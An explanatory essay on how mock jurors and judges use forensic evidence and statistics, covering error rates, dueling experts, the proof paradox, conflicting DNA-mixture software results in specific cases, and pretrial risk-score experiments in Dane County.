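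Presenting the evidence as counts of people seems to help more. Lindsey and colleagues (2003) used a profile that one person in a million shares and a laboratory with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. If the laboratory tested 10 million men, about 10 would share the profile by chance and about 100 others would be wrongly reported as matches, so the true source would be one of roughly 111 men with a reported match. Participants who received expected numbers of true and false matches gave more accurate probabilities than those who did not.

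Unlike these experiments, one by Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), with 900 participants, tested whether people react differently to a type of evidence they already trust. According to CSAFE's *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, each participant read about a convenience store robbery in which one piece of evidence, either a fingerprint or a voice comparison, linked the defendant to the crime. The expert either declared a match or gave a likelihood ratio. Some participants then read jury instructions that included an error rate, while others read generic instructions.

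Hearing the error rate reduced guilty verdicts only when the expert had declared a fingerprint match. It made no clear difference when the expert gave a likelihood ratio for the fingerprint, or when the evidence was a voice comparison, which people trusted less from the start.

An error rate makes people doubt some methods more than others. The effect may depend more on a method's reputation than on its accuracy, because people who already distrust a method have little confidence to lose. CSAFE warns that jurors may distrust a new technique even when it is more reliable than an old one.

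People may also be right not to give a likelihood ratio less weight after hearing an error rate. An error rate of 1 in 100 caps the usable ratio at 100, but in most experiments people already give ratios an effective weight below 10, so they have no reason to lower it further.

### An opposing expert

Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, ran a mock trial with 1,716 American adults eligible for jury service. The defendant was accused of robbery, and in most versions a prosecution expert testified that a fingerprint was the defendant's. Some participants also heard one of three defence experts, who testified either that fingerprint comparison is subjective and can go wrong, that the print in this case was too poor to compare, or that it could not be the defendant's.

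Participants also said whether they thought false convictions or false acquittals were worse. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025) gives the results, with the average estimate of the chance that the defendant committed the robbery for each attitude:

| Evidence | Voted to convict | Estimate if errors equally bad | Estimate if false convictions worse | Estimate if false acquittals worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
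| No fingerprint | 24% | 47% | 49% | 47% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% | 77% | 73% | 81% |
| Defence expert: method can err | 58% | 68% | 60% | 73% |
| Defence expert: print too poor | 38% | 54% | 55% | 69% |
| Defence expert: not the defendant's | 32% | 53% | 48% | 52% |

The fingerprint raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. The general criticism removed about a third of that increase, the criticism of the print nearly three-quarters, and the contradictory finding about 85%. This order makes sense because a specific fault in the evidence is more relevant to a case than a general risk of error. It also fits what happened before judges, where Ortiz succeeded and Anderson failed.

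Two equally credible examiners who contradict each other should leave jurors about where they started, and the average estimates did return almost to that point. But the prosecution's evidence was the same in every version, so the experiment can't show whether jurors would have resisted a bad rebuttal of a good match. Jurors who can't tell which expert is right may give a mistaken defence expert as much weight as a correct one. If so, being able to pay for an expert matters a great deal, because a defendant without one would be in the position shown in the 76% row.

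The effect also depended on which error jurors thought was worse. When the defence expert called the print too poor to compare, the average estimate was 55% rather than 73% among people who thought false convictions were worse, and 69% rather than 81% among those who thought false acquittals were worse. Only the flat contradiction brought both groups down to about half.

### Instructions and tutorials

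A judge can also change how sure jurors feel they need to be before convicting by defining reasonable doubt more or less strictly. Kaye and colleagues cite an experiment by Kerr and colleagues in which people given a strict definition set the minimum probability for conviction at 0.87 on average, compared with 0.82 for people given a lax definition or none. A strict definition makes jurors more cautious about every kind of evidence, but it doesn't help them judge any particular number.

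There is little evidence that tutorials do better. Thompson, Grady and Morrison tested a video explanation of likelihood ratios and found that it had little effect, though Lindsey and colleagues found that expected counts did help. Rogers and Vanderplas added photographs and charts to firearms testimony and detected no difference in how reliable people found it.

A clear explanation may also persuade people without teaching them anything. *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,853 mock jurors evaluated an expert on touch DNA, the tiny amounts of DNA people leave on objects they handle. Jurors who found the explanation more satisfying rated the expert more highly, and those who rated the expert more highly were more likely to convict. The expert's education, gender and contact with the evidence had no consistent effect on verdicts.

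Gittings and colleagues advise lawyers to choose experts who communicate well. That is good advice for winning cases, but jurors can be satisfied by an explanation they don't understand, and a fluent expert can give a satisfying explanation of an unreliable result. People already inclined to convict may also have been easier to satisfy.

Some researchers have used language models as stand-in jurors. NYU Shanghai's *AI Models Show Promise in Evaluating Complex Forensic Evidence in Legal Contexts* describes an experiment that gave models the same firearms testimony that human participants had read in a 2020 study. The models lowered their estimates of guilt after cross-examination, and those with added specialist knowledge were consistently more cautious than standard ones. This caution does not show that the models could tell reliable testimony from unreliable, and their responses are weak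 evidence of how a human jury would behave.

### What sixty juries made of the DNA match

Kaye and colleagues' mock trial is useful because each side made at least one bad argument, and jurors had to recognise it.

The prosecution's argument concerned heteroplasmy, which means that a person carries two versions of mitochondrial DNA. Because of this possibility, the FBI does not exclude a man whose type differs from the sample at a single position. The defence expert found nine such men in the database. If they are counted, the test would fail to exclude 10 in 5,072 men, or about 57 white men in the area instead of six. The prosecutor replied that this was irrelevant because nobody had shown that the defendant was heteroplasmic. About two-thirds of jurors rejected this argument. They were right to do so, because the defence's figure was about how many other men the test would fail to exclude.

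Jurors did worse with the defence lawyer's claim that the match was worthless because other men would match too. About 40% agreed and only half rejected it. The claim was wrong because the match narrowed the suspects from roughly 29,000 white men to 57.

Both results could have come from many jurors simply distrusting the DNA, rather than from discernment in the first case and confusion in the second. The right answer to the prosecutor's argument favoured the defence, and the right answer to the defence lawyer's favoured the prosecution, so a juror who distrusted the DNA would have got the first right and the second wrong.

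Jurors showed little sign of being overwhelmed by the 99.98% figure. Only 69% agreed that the evidence excluded at least 99% of the population, although both experts' figures implied that it did. Some doubted the database, and a significant minority worried about contamination.

Kaye and colleagues also looked for the prosecutor's fallacy, which neither the prosecutor nor the FBI analyst had suggested. Nearly half of jurors agreed that there was "about a 1% chance" that someone else had committed the crime, but they could have reached that number from the other evidence. Among jurors who accepted the 99% exclusion figure, 55% agreed with the statement, compared with 39% of those who did not accept it. The difference gives about 16% as a rough estimate of how many committed the fallacy. Kaye and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate depends on a big "if", since the two groups may have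 differed in other ways.

Unlike participants in most such experiments, these jurors deliberated. Their average estimate that the defendant was the robber rose from 69% before deliberation to 75% after, and the median rose from 80% to 90%. Fewer people answered 50%, an answer that often means "I don't know".

Discussion gave jurors a chance to combine the match with the other evidence. One juror pointed out that not all 57 men would have the robber's height, weight and scar. If one in 20 of them fitted the description, about three would remain. This is the correct way to use a modest match, and it answers the defence lawyer's argument better than the prosecutor did. The experiment does not show that deliberation made verdicts more accurate, because Kaye and colleagues did not ask jurors how much weight they gave the other evidence.

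### When the source is an algorithm

Most of these challenges targeted human experts. Rogers and Vanderplas tested what happens when software supports the expert. Their participants read about Richard Cole, charged with an attempted robbery at a convenience store. The only evidence was a comparison between a bullet from the scene and a gun found in a car. Some participants read a firearms examiner's conclusion. Others also read testimony from a developer of a program that scans the scratches on two bullets and scores their similarity from 0 to 1, along with a description of the program.

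Of the 569 participants in the analysis, 62% convicted when the examiner declared a match, 7% when the comparison was inconclusive and 5% when the examiner ruled the gun out. Adding the program made little difference. Participants did not seem to read its score (0.989 for the match) as the probability that Cole was guilty. They were somewhat less confident in their understanding of the program than of the examiner.

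This is only weak evidence that jurors treat software and examiners alike. The program always agreed with the examiner, so participants never had to choose between them. About 89% of participants gave the examiner's comparison one of the top two reliability ratings, which left little room for the program to raise the ratings. Rogers and Vanderplas call this scale compression and recommend adding more doubt to the scenario, for instance through a cross-examination about error rates.

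In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked Japanese adults to choose between a prison sentence and a suspended one for a woman who had killed her husband. An experienced judge and an AI trained on past cases always gave opposite recommendations. In half the versions, the husband had abused her. The researchers expected people to prefer the human judge in those versions because the case called for sympathy.

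On a scale from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison), the average answer was 3.43 when the husband had been abusive and 5.20 when he had not. Which adviser had recommended prison made no detectable difference. A second experiment, about a man who had killed his terminally ill mother, had the same result.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors may give AI opinions as much weight as a judge's. But the experiment had no condition in which the advisers agreed or participants received no advice, so the same pattern of answers could have come from participants who ignored both advisers. In the first experiment, 948 of the 1,735 participants failed an attention check and were excluded from the main analysis.

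Other research is mixed on whether people discount a judgment because a machine made it. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a 2026 reanalysis of the Japanese data, notes that people sometimes favour algorithms for statistical tasks and avoid them for tasks that need empathy. In the experiments behind *A moral Turing test*, which did not involve juries, people agreed less with a judgment when they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. Calculating a DNA ratio looks more like a statistical task than a moral one, so jurors may not discount it for coming from a program. No experiment covered here tested this directly by giving people the same ratio from a program and from a human expert and then challenging both.

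AI-generated photographs and recordings raise a different question, whether the exhibit is genuine. With a DNA ratio, everyone accepts that the program produced the number, and the dispute is over whether it is right. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents a paper arguing that American evidence rules assume people can tell real media from synthetic media.

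### The Wells effect

In the mitochondrial DNA trial, a quarter of the jurors who voted to acquit put the chance that the defendant was the robber at 90% or more. Perhaps they wanted more certainty before convicting. But the psychologist Gary Wells found a similar gap between probability and verdict, known as the Wells effect, in civil cases, where a plaintiff normally needs only to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

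*The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describes the original experiments, published in 1992. A bus runs over the dog of Mrs Prob, who is colour-blind. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company use the road. In one version, an official testifies that Blue Bus runs 80% of the buses on that road. In another, a weigh-station attendant whose records are right 80% of the time recorded a blue bus ten minutes before the accident, ten minutes' drive away.

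In both versions, people put the chance that a blue bus was responsible at about 80%, but far more found the company liable when they heard from the attendant. Most who had only the traffic figure refused to find it liable, although 80% is well above the civil standard.

Wells suggested that people want evidence whose truth depends on what happened. If a grey bus hit the dog, the attendant probably made a mistake, so a juror who believes the attendant has to believe that the bus was blue. The traffic figure would be true even if a grey bus had hit the dog, so a juror can accept it without believing that the bus was blue.

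Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, replicated the effect and tested this explanation, and Tripp reports that their results went against it. To test whether people simply prefer a human witness, they also had a computer program conclude that Blue Bus was responsible, and participants accepted its conclusion as readily as a person's. A contested probability from software may therefore face less resistance than a bare frequency, provided the software draws a conclusion about the case.

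Niedermeier and colleagues found the most consistent support for the idea that people hesitate when they can easily imagine the defendant being innocent. However, how easily participants could imagine this explained only part of the difference in verdicts. Sykes and Johnson (1999) proposed that people decide by how surprised they would be to learn the less likely story was true, but surprise explained verdicts in only one of their conditions.

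Tripp, then an undergraduate, gave 152 psychology students either two or seven colours to memorise while they judged the case. The longer list was meant to leave less capacity for careful thought. The results gave some support to the idea that people need careful thought to reach a verdict but not to estimate a probability. Tripp called for further studies.

The gap also does not seem to come from misunderstanding the legal standard. In *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, McKinlay (2017) told some of 67 law students that "more probable than not" meant 51%, and concluded that probabilistic evidence still led to incorrect decisions on liability.

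Philosophers call this puzzle the proof paradox, and disagree about whether the reluctance is a mistake. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Thomson, 'Liability and Individualized Evidence'* sets out a criminal version by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Two people fire at Summers, a single pellet hits, and 95% of the pellets were Tice's. Even if 95% is enough to convict, many people would be reluctant to convict Tice of murder rather than attempted murder. Thomson argued that courts need individualised evidence, which has a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. A witness's report of a blue bus normally has such a connection, because the bus caused the witness to see blue, but the company's share of traffic has no such link to the accident.

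One version of the bus experiment doesn't fit Thomson's account well. Tripp's students read that tyre tracks on the dog matched 80% of Blue's buses and 20% of Grey's. The bus that hit the dog made those tracks, so the causal link that the account requires is present. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, the same as for an attendant who is right 80% of the time about buses of either colour. Yet in earlier research, people found liability less often with the tracks than with the attendant. Thomson's account could still be right about what courts should do, but it doesn't explain what mock jurors do.

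Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, discusses two explanations, based on knowledge and belief, for why statistics might not be enough to find someone liable. On the knowledge view, a court should find someone liable only if it can know that the person did it, and statistics alone don't provide knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets will almost certainly lose, but doesn't know it before the draw. The belief view is similar, but requires evidence that justifies outright belief, not just high confidence. Krauss argues that statistical evidence can be enough. The attendant's record is also a problem for the knowledge view, because people rely on it even though it is wrong one time in five and so hardly provides knowledge.

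Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, argues that the plaintiff should win the bus case if courts want accurate verdicts and favour neither party. On this view, the attendant's testimony carries the same risk of error as the statistic, which only makes that risk visible. Always finding Blue liable would produce about 20 wrong verdicts in 100 such accidents, compared with about 80 if courts never did.

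One reply is about incentives. If courts always found Blue liable, Blue would pay for all 100 accidents after causing about 80, while Grey would pay for none and have less reason to drive carefully. This is a good reason for courts to hesitate over a market share, even when it makes liability probable. It is a much weaker reason to hesitate over a DNA ratio, which depends on a trace from the crime and would normally be low for an innocent person. A reoffending score is closer to the market share, since it is also a group frequency.

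## What to do when two programs disagree

Mock jurors who heard two fingerprint experts contradict each other ended up with roughly the views they had started with. When two DNA programs disagree, adjudicators have more information to weigh, because both programs usually start from the same laboratory data and an expert can often trace the difference between their answers to particular settings and peaks.

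### A ratio of 24 and a ratio of 1.2 million

In a federal drug case in California, the defendant asked for DNA tests on two packages of drugs. One was a plastic bag with a faint DNA mixture on the outside, apparently from two people. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reports that STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed to the mixture. TrueAllele's ratio for the same hypothesis was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

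Both results helped the defendant, so the prosecutors asked the judge to exclude the DNA evidence. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*, know of no earlier case in which prosecutors tried to exclude results from probabilistic genotyping software. The judge held a hearing but never ruled, because the defendant pleaded guilty in a deal that dropped the more serious possession charge.

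Nobody in the published dispute is neutral. Thompson had advised the prosecutors. John Buckleton, one of Kalafut's co-authors, helped develop STRmix, and TrueAllele's founder, Mark Perlin, wrote the reply from its side.

Thompson went through the results locus by locus and traced the gap to thresholds, modelling methods, mixture proportions and a special procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci. Laboratories ignore peaks below a threshold height because noise and copying artefacts also produce small peaks. This laboratory's threshold was 40 relative fluorescence units, which left STRmix with 24 peaks at 14 loci. TrueAllele has no such threshold and used ten peaks at each of 21 loci, 210 in all, relying on its model to separate noise from DNA.

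The programs also produced different estimates of how much DNA each person had left. When the company behind TrueAllele reran STRmix at 40 rfu, STRmix estimated one contributor's share at 19%. TrueAllele's three runs put both shares between 40% and 60%. Several of the defendant's alleles were missing at loci with short DNA fragments, which survive damage best. Drop-out explains a missing allele more easily if the person left a fifth of the DNA than if they left half, so the 19% estimate should weaken the case for exclusion.

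The special procedure was a floor, the lowest value TrueAllele allows for the ratio at one locus. A simulation may land on a genotype so rarely that the estimated ratio is almost zero, and without a floor one such locus could outweigh all the others. If a floor of 1/100 applied at two loci, lowering it to 1/1,000 would make the overall ratio 100 times more favourable to the defendant. Thompson called the procedure ad hoc. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, answer that the floor rests on a validation study of drop-out that they presented at a conference in 2013.

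### Unequal data

Perlin, Butt and Wilson blame the gap on the amount of data each program received. To test this, Cybergenetics reran STRmix at ten thresholds. These are some of the results from Cybergenetics' *All mixed up*, a conference poster:

| Threshold (rfu) | Peaks used | STRmix ratio against contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 24 | 14 |
| 30 | 29 | 740 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
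| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |
| 0 | 210 | Infinite |

Including fourteen extra peaks, all between 20 and 40 rfu, made the ratio about two million times larger, so Perlin, Butt and Wilson are right that the threshold can account for most of the gap. The ratio of 14 at 40 rfu is a central estimate, while the 24 in the case was the end of STRmix's uncertainty range.

The results do not fit neatly with the explanation that more data yields more information. The ratio fell between thresholds of 20 and 10 rfu, and with no threshold STRmix treated the defendant's contribution as impossible, a stronger conclusion than TrueAllele's. TrueAllele's results also varied. Its three runs each compared the defendant with two inferred contributors, giving six ratios against contribution that ranged from about 9,000 to 4 billion. The company's summary figure, about 2 million, is the average of these six on a logarithmic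 scale.

Kalafut and colleagues found much the same effect when they reran STRmix at 25 rfu. Eleven more alleles appeared, including seven that the defendant does not have, and the ratio against contribution rose to about 125,000. TrueAllele's ratio was about 1.7 million, so the gap between the programs shrank from 50,000-fold to about 13-fold. But the researchers say the closer agreement does not make the new figure better, because nobody knows whether the faint peaks are DNA or artefacts. They also object to Thompson's advice to repeat such analyses at several thresholds in casework, because an analyst with a dozen ratios could pick the most convenient one.

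Thompson also wanted the analyst to try three contributors instead of two. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person, and their own numbers show how much the assumption matters. At 25 rfu, the ratio in favour of contribution was 0.000008 with two people and 0.05 with three. One published way to allow for doubt about the count is

LR = LR₂ × p₂ + LR₃ × p₃

where p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of two and three contributors, given the peaks and assuming that the defendant is not one of them. STRmix's own method for a variable count gave 0.00006, which they describe as close to the two-person result. It is about seven times weaker, though, and roughly what the formula gives if p₃ is 1 in 1,000. If p₃ were 1 in 100, the ratio against contribution would drop from 125,000 to about 2,000.

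### What the gap does to a decision

Suppose that, based on the other evidence, the odds that the defendant contributed to the DNA sample are 10 to 1. STRmix's likelihood ratio of 24 against contribution reduces those odds to 10 to 24, a probability of about 29%. TrueAllele's ratio of 1.2 million against contribution reduces the probability to less than 0.001%.

Even the 29% depends on a reporting choice. The analyst reported the lower end of STRmix's range for the ratio in favour of contribution. That is cautious when the evidence incriminates someone, but here, as Thompson pointed out, it gave the figure most favourable to the defendant. Kalafut and colleagues mention another STRmix figure from the case, 0.11, a ratio of about 9 against contribution. Using that figure raises the probability to 52%.

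Allowing for laboratory error narrows the gap. If a mix-up or similar mistake would wrongly exclude one true contributor in 1,000, the usable ratios become about 23 and 1,000, and the probabilities about 30% and 1%. Kalafut and colleagues also point out that the bag's DNA is limited evidence of anyone's actions, because there are doubts about how people had stored and handled the bag.

A juror who won't convict unless contribution is at least 90% likely would acquit on either figure unless the other evidence were very strong. Overcoming a ratio of 24 against contribution would take prior odds of 216 to 1 in favor of it, which clear video of the defendant handling the bag might provide. Overcoming a ratio of 1.2 million would take prior odds of nearly 11 million to 1. The dispute between the programs therefore matters most when the rest of the prosecution's case is very strong.

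### The Hillary case

In October 2011, someone strangled twelve-year-old Garrett Phillips in an apartment in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother and briefly lived with the family. The state police laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample it could compare except scrapings from the fingernails of the boy's left hand, which held too little information to include or exclude him. The laboratory sent the data from the scrapings to Cybergenetics in 2013. After a grand jury indicted Hillary in 2014, prosecutors asked Buckleton to analyse the same data with STRmix.

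Accounts of what the programs found conflict. PCAST (2017), a council of science advisers to the US president, wrote only that the programs had reached "differing" conclusions. Cybergenetics' *STRmix precluded as inadmissible DNA evidence in Hillary case* (2016) stated that TrueAllele had shown that Hillary was not connected to the DNA. The judge's order in *The People of the State of New York against Oral Nicholas Hillary* (Catena, 2016) describes the TrueAllele results as "inconclusive". An email Perlin wrote in October 2014, quoted by Kalafut and colleagues, falls between those two descriptions. He wrote that the ratio was about 1 at best and usually below 1, and that the computer's analysis did not support a contribution from Hillary, though one remained possible.

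STRmix's result clearly pointed towards Hillary. Catena's order gives no likelihood ratio, but according to STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, Buckleton reported a ratio of 526,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor, with a lower bound of 335,000. If the other evidence had put the odds that he was a contributor at 1 to 100, the lower bound would have raised them to 3,350 to 1, while a ratio of 1 would have left them unchanged.

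This dispute was also about faint peaks. There was about 100 times as much of the boy's DNA as of the other contributor's. At the state laboratory's threshold of 50 rfu, eleven alleles matched Hillary's and none were unexplained. Perlin told the court that there were potentially exculpatory peaks between 30 and 50 rfu, and that STRmix would exclude Hillary at a threshold of 30.

Catena excluded the STRmix result without deciding which program was right. He accepted that scientists generally regard STRmix as reliable. But the state laboratory had never validated it on its own samples, so Buckleton had to borrow settings from elsewhere. One was a rate of zero for drop-in (stray alleles), although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Catena also excluded a random match probability of 1 in 39 million, because that method could not count Hillary's missing alleles against a match. In September,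 Catena refused to reconsider, and Hillary was later acquitted.

This ground for exclusion probably arises less often now. According to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), STRmix's makers reported in March 2025 that 91 forensic laboratories in the United States used it. In *The People of the State of New York against Marvin Chartelain*, Gopee (December 2025) refused to hold a hearing on whether scientists generally accept STRmix.

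### Cutoffs in Germany

According to Buckleton, Susik and colleagues (2023), in *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix™*, four programs gave ratios for the same samples that differed 10,000-fold. Partly for that reason, the German forensic specialists Hahn and colleagues recommended that experts call any ratio below 1 million inconclusive. At 30 billion, an expert may state that there is no reasonable doubt about whose DNA it is.

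Under this rule, the STRmix ratio in Hillary's case would have been inconclusive. In Gissantaner's case, the expert would have reported the 49 million to the court as a ratio. In Anderson's case, the expert could have named him as the source because the ratio was 11.5 trillion.

Berger, Kruijver and colleagues objected in a commentary that the cutoffs recommended by Hahn and colleagues distort what a likelihood ratio means. Hahn and colleagues replied in *Authors' response* (2023) that an expert in Germany is part of the court, not a witness for one side, and that a case usually has only one. They added that judges always ask what the ratio means in the expert's opinion.

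Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2025), in *Scientific imperialism*, reply that German law leaves that judgement to the court, whatever judges ask for. They also make an argument from decision theory. Naming someone as the source is justified only if

likelihood ratio × prior odds > cost of a false attribution ÷ cost of a missed one

If a false attribution is 1,000 times worse than a missed one, a likelihood ratio of 30 billion is enough to justify an attribution whenever the prior odds are better than 1 to 30 million. Most suspects would meet that condition, but the expert knows neither the prior odds nor how much worse one error is than the other, so the decision belongs to the court.

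The lower cutoff seems harder to defend because it would discard a ratio of 900,000. Even if the program had overstated that ratio 10,000-fold, the corrected ratio would be 90, which is enough to turn odds of 1 to 10 into 9 to 1.

It can also let a bad result through. Buckleton and colleagues describe a National Institute of Standards and Technology test that used a mixture of DNA from four people in equal amounts, chosen so that their peaks fitted three people perfectly. The test included a fictional non-contributor made up of the real contributors' alleles. When the number of contributors was set at three, STRmix gave a ratio of about 1.7 billion against this person having contributed, while EuroForMix gave about 1.5 million in favour, which is above the German cutoff.

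Buckleton and colleagues explain that EuroForMix finds the best-fitting conditions separately under each hypothesis. If the invented person was assumed to have contributed, the best fit was three roughly equal shares. If not, it was shares of about two to one, with almost nothing for the third person. STRmix instead averages over many possible conditions. The explanation is plausible, but Buckleton and two co-authors developed STRmix, and the team chose an example in which EuroForMix did badly.

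### Rerunning both programs

When two programs disagree, the obvious step is to give them the same inputs. The best evidence for this comes from Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins (2024), who ran TrueAllele and STRmix on 48 mixtures they had made for *A tale of two PG systems*. The programs agreed on whether the result supported contribution, opposed it or was inconclusive in about 91% of 152 comparisons, and contradicted each other outright in only two. Their ratios diverged more for people who left less than 100 picograms of DNA. When the researchers lowered STRmix's threshold to 10 rfu for seven of the mixtures with conflicting conclusions, its ratios for those people moved closer to TrueAllele's.

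A rerun can replace a question jurors can't settle, which program is better, with one that experts can test, though it doesn't show which answer is right. In the California case, the testable question is whether peaks between 25 and 40 rfu on this laboratory's equipment are usually real. The laboratory could answer it with samples from known people. To meet the objection about picking convenient ratios, the expert can choose the new settings before seeing their effect and then disclose every run.

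When two programs agree after a rerun, as in Anderson's case, their agreement is weaker support than it looks because they may share a mistake. At a low threshold, both programs would count the same artefacts as DNA. Buckleton and colleagues found that a program with nearly the same biological model as STRmix, but a different simulation method, usually gave similar ratios. That is good evidence that the simulations work, but it does very little to show that the model is right.

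Suppose each of two programs has a 1% chance of falsely incriminating someone through a fault of its own, and there is a 1% chance that a shared assumption makes both do so. The error ceiling for one program is then about 50. Agreement between them raises it only to about 99, because the shared 1% remains. If all the faults were independent, agreement would raise it to about 2,500. A second program therefore adds most when it uses a different model and analyzes the raw data afresh, though testing a new sample would add even more.

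### Combining the two ratios

An expert could instead report both ratios and let the jury decide. Cybergenetics' *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (2024) argues that courts should see STRmix's results over a range of thresholds. Disclosure is fair to both sides, but this argument also favours Cybergenetics' own product, which has no threshold to vary. Kalafut and colleagues warn that a court could end up with twelve numbers. A juror also can't do much with "between 24 and 1.2 million" without some way to combine the two ratios.

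Let A and B be the two ratios, both stated in favour of the same hypothesis, and let w be the probability that the program behind A is the one to trust. If both programs explain the peaks equally well under the favoured hypothesis, a rough combined ratio is

1 ÷ [w/A + (1 − w)/B]

For the bag in the California case, with prior odds of 10 to 1 that the defendant contributed, this gives:

| Trust in STRmix's 24 | Combined ratio against contribution | Probability that the defendant contributed |
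|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 29% |
| 50% | 48 | 17% |
| 10% | 240 | 4% |
| 1% | 2,400 | 0.4% |
| 0% | 1.2 million | 0.0008% |

Unless a juror is almost certain that TrueAllele is right, the combined ratio stays much closer to 24 than to 1.2 million. In Hillary's case, a juror who trusts a ratio of 335,000 and a ratio of 1 equally would get a combined ratio of about 2.

This is a reason to prefer the more cautious figure, the one closer to 1. But in a criminal trial, people may also call a figure cautious because it protects the defendant. In Hillary's case, the ratio of 1 was cautious in both senses, but in the California case, the ratio closer to 1 helped the prosecution. A lawyer who asks for "the conservative number" should therefore have to say which sense they mean.

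### Relying on the better-tested program

Kalafut and colleagues borrow an analogy from Charles Berger. Nobody can learn tomorrow's weather from the fact that two forecasters disagree, but it is easy to choose between them if one has been right on 90% of the last 1,000 days and the other on 50%. Thompson and Kalafut disagree about nearly everything else, but both want the programs tested on samples from known people. PCAST told judges to check that published tests cover the kind of sample in the case, including the amount of DNA and the suspect's share of it.

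The relevant record is how well each program is calibrated. In a calibrated program, a ratio of 1,000 turns up 1,000 times as often for true contributors as for other people. This is harder to test for ratios that exclude someone. Researchers can simulate millions of non-contributors to look for false inclusions, but they need real mixtures from known people to look for false exclusions. If a laboratory tested 300 known contributors to faint mixtures and wrongly excluded none, the true rate of false exclusions could still be 1%, so its tests would directly support an exclusion ratio of only about 100. Perlin, Butt and Wilson report a false-negative rate of 1 in 222 million for the bag, but TrueAllele calculated that rate from its own results, so the rate can't serve as an outside check on the program.

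This is the best way to choose between programs if one of them has a good record on similar samples. If neither does, a judge can exclude both ratios. That would have been reasonable in Hillary's case, because the mixture was extreme and the programs disagreed about whether there was any evidence against him.

Excluding the DNA evidence would have been harsher in the California case, where both programs' results favoured the defendant. An expert could have testified that the DNA gave some support to the defendant's account, and that specialists disagreed about how much because they disagreed about the faint peaks. Kalafut and colleagues thought the sample hardly needed a ratio, since the visible peaks already gave some support for excluding the defendant as a contributor.

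## How judges and juries use risk scores

A juror usually weighs a DNA ratio once, but a bail judge may see risk scores every working day for years. Researchers can compare thousands of decisions that judges made with and without a score, and can often see what the defendants did afterwards. Most of this evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge sets the terms of release for someone awaiting trial.

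### The score, the category and the recommendation

In 2018 a court commissioner in Dane County, Wisconsin, was setting bail for a man who faced several misdemeanour charges and had once failed to appear in court. The commissioner thought it a "close call", according to PBS Wisconsin. A risk tool recommended a signature bond, which is release without payment on a signed promise to return, and the commissioner agreed. The man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but he broke his promise in October. One case can't show whether the tool was right, because a 30% risk is consistent with either outcome.

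The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. It uses nine facts about a person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for the risk of a violent offence. Each jurisdiction sets its own formula for turning these results into a recommendation. In Dane County, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

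Two counties could therefore give a defendant the same scores but make opposite recommendations. A judge who overrides a recommendation may accept the prediction and disagree only with the cutoff.

Pretrial risk tools are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites an earlier review of six such tools, including the PSA. Their accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.7 means that, for a randomly chosen pair of defendants, one who went on to offend and one who did not, the tool will rank the offender as riskier about 70% of the time. A tool's risk score therefore deserves some weight, but not much, and a judge who often departs from it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

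### The Dane County trial

Dane County agreed to test the PSA before relying on it. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the printout only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not arrange for a case to get an even number, so the two groups should have differed only by chance.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They compared the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail with the recommendation, which the county calculated in every case:

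| Judge's decision | Judge did not see the printout | Judge saw the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Milder than recommended | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Harsher than recommended | 9.4% | 7.4% |

In the trial, the judge disagreed with the formula's recommendation in 24.5% of cases with the printout and about 30% without it. The 30% figure is often cited as the override rate, but without the printout the judge had no recommendation to override. The review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi makes the same mistake when it reports that judges with the printout followed it 70% of the time. The judge and the formula use much of the same record, so they would agree in about 70% of cases anyway, and the printout added only 5.6 percentage points. An agreement rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a tool's influence.

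The printout also changed who received cash bail more than how many people did. The share was 25.2% without it and 25.6% with it.

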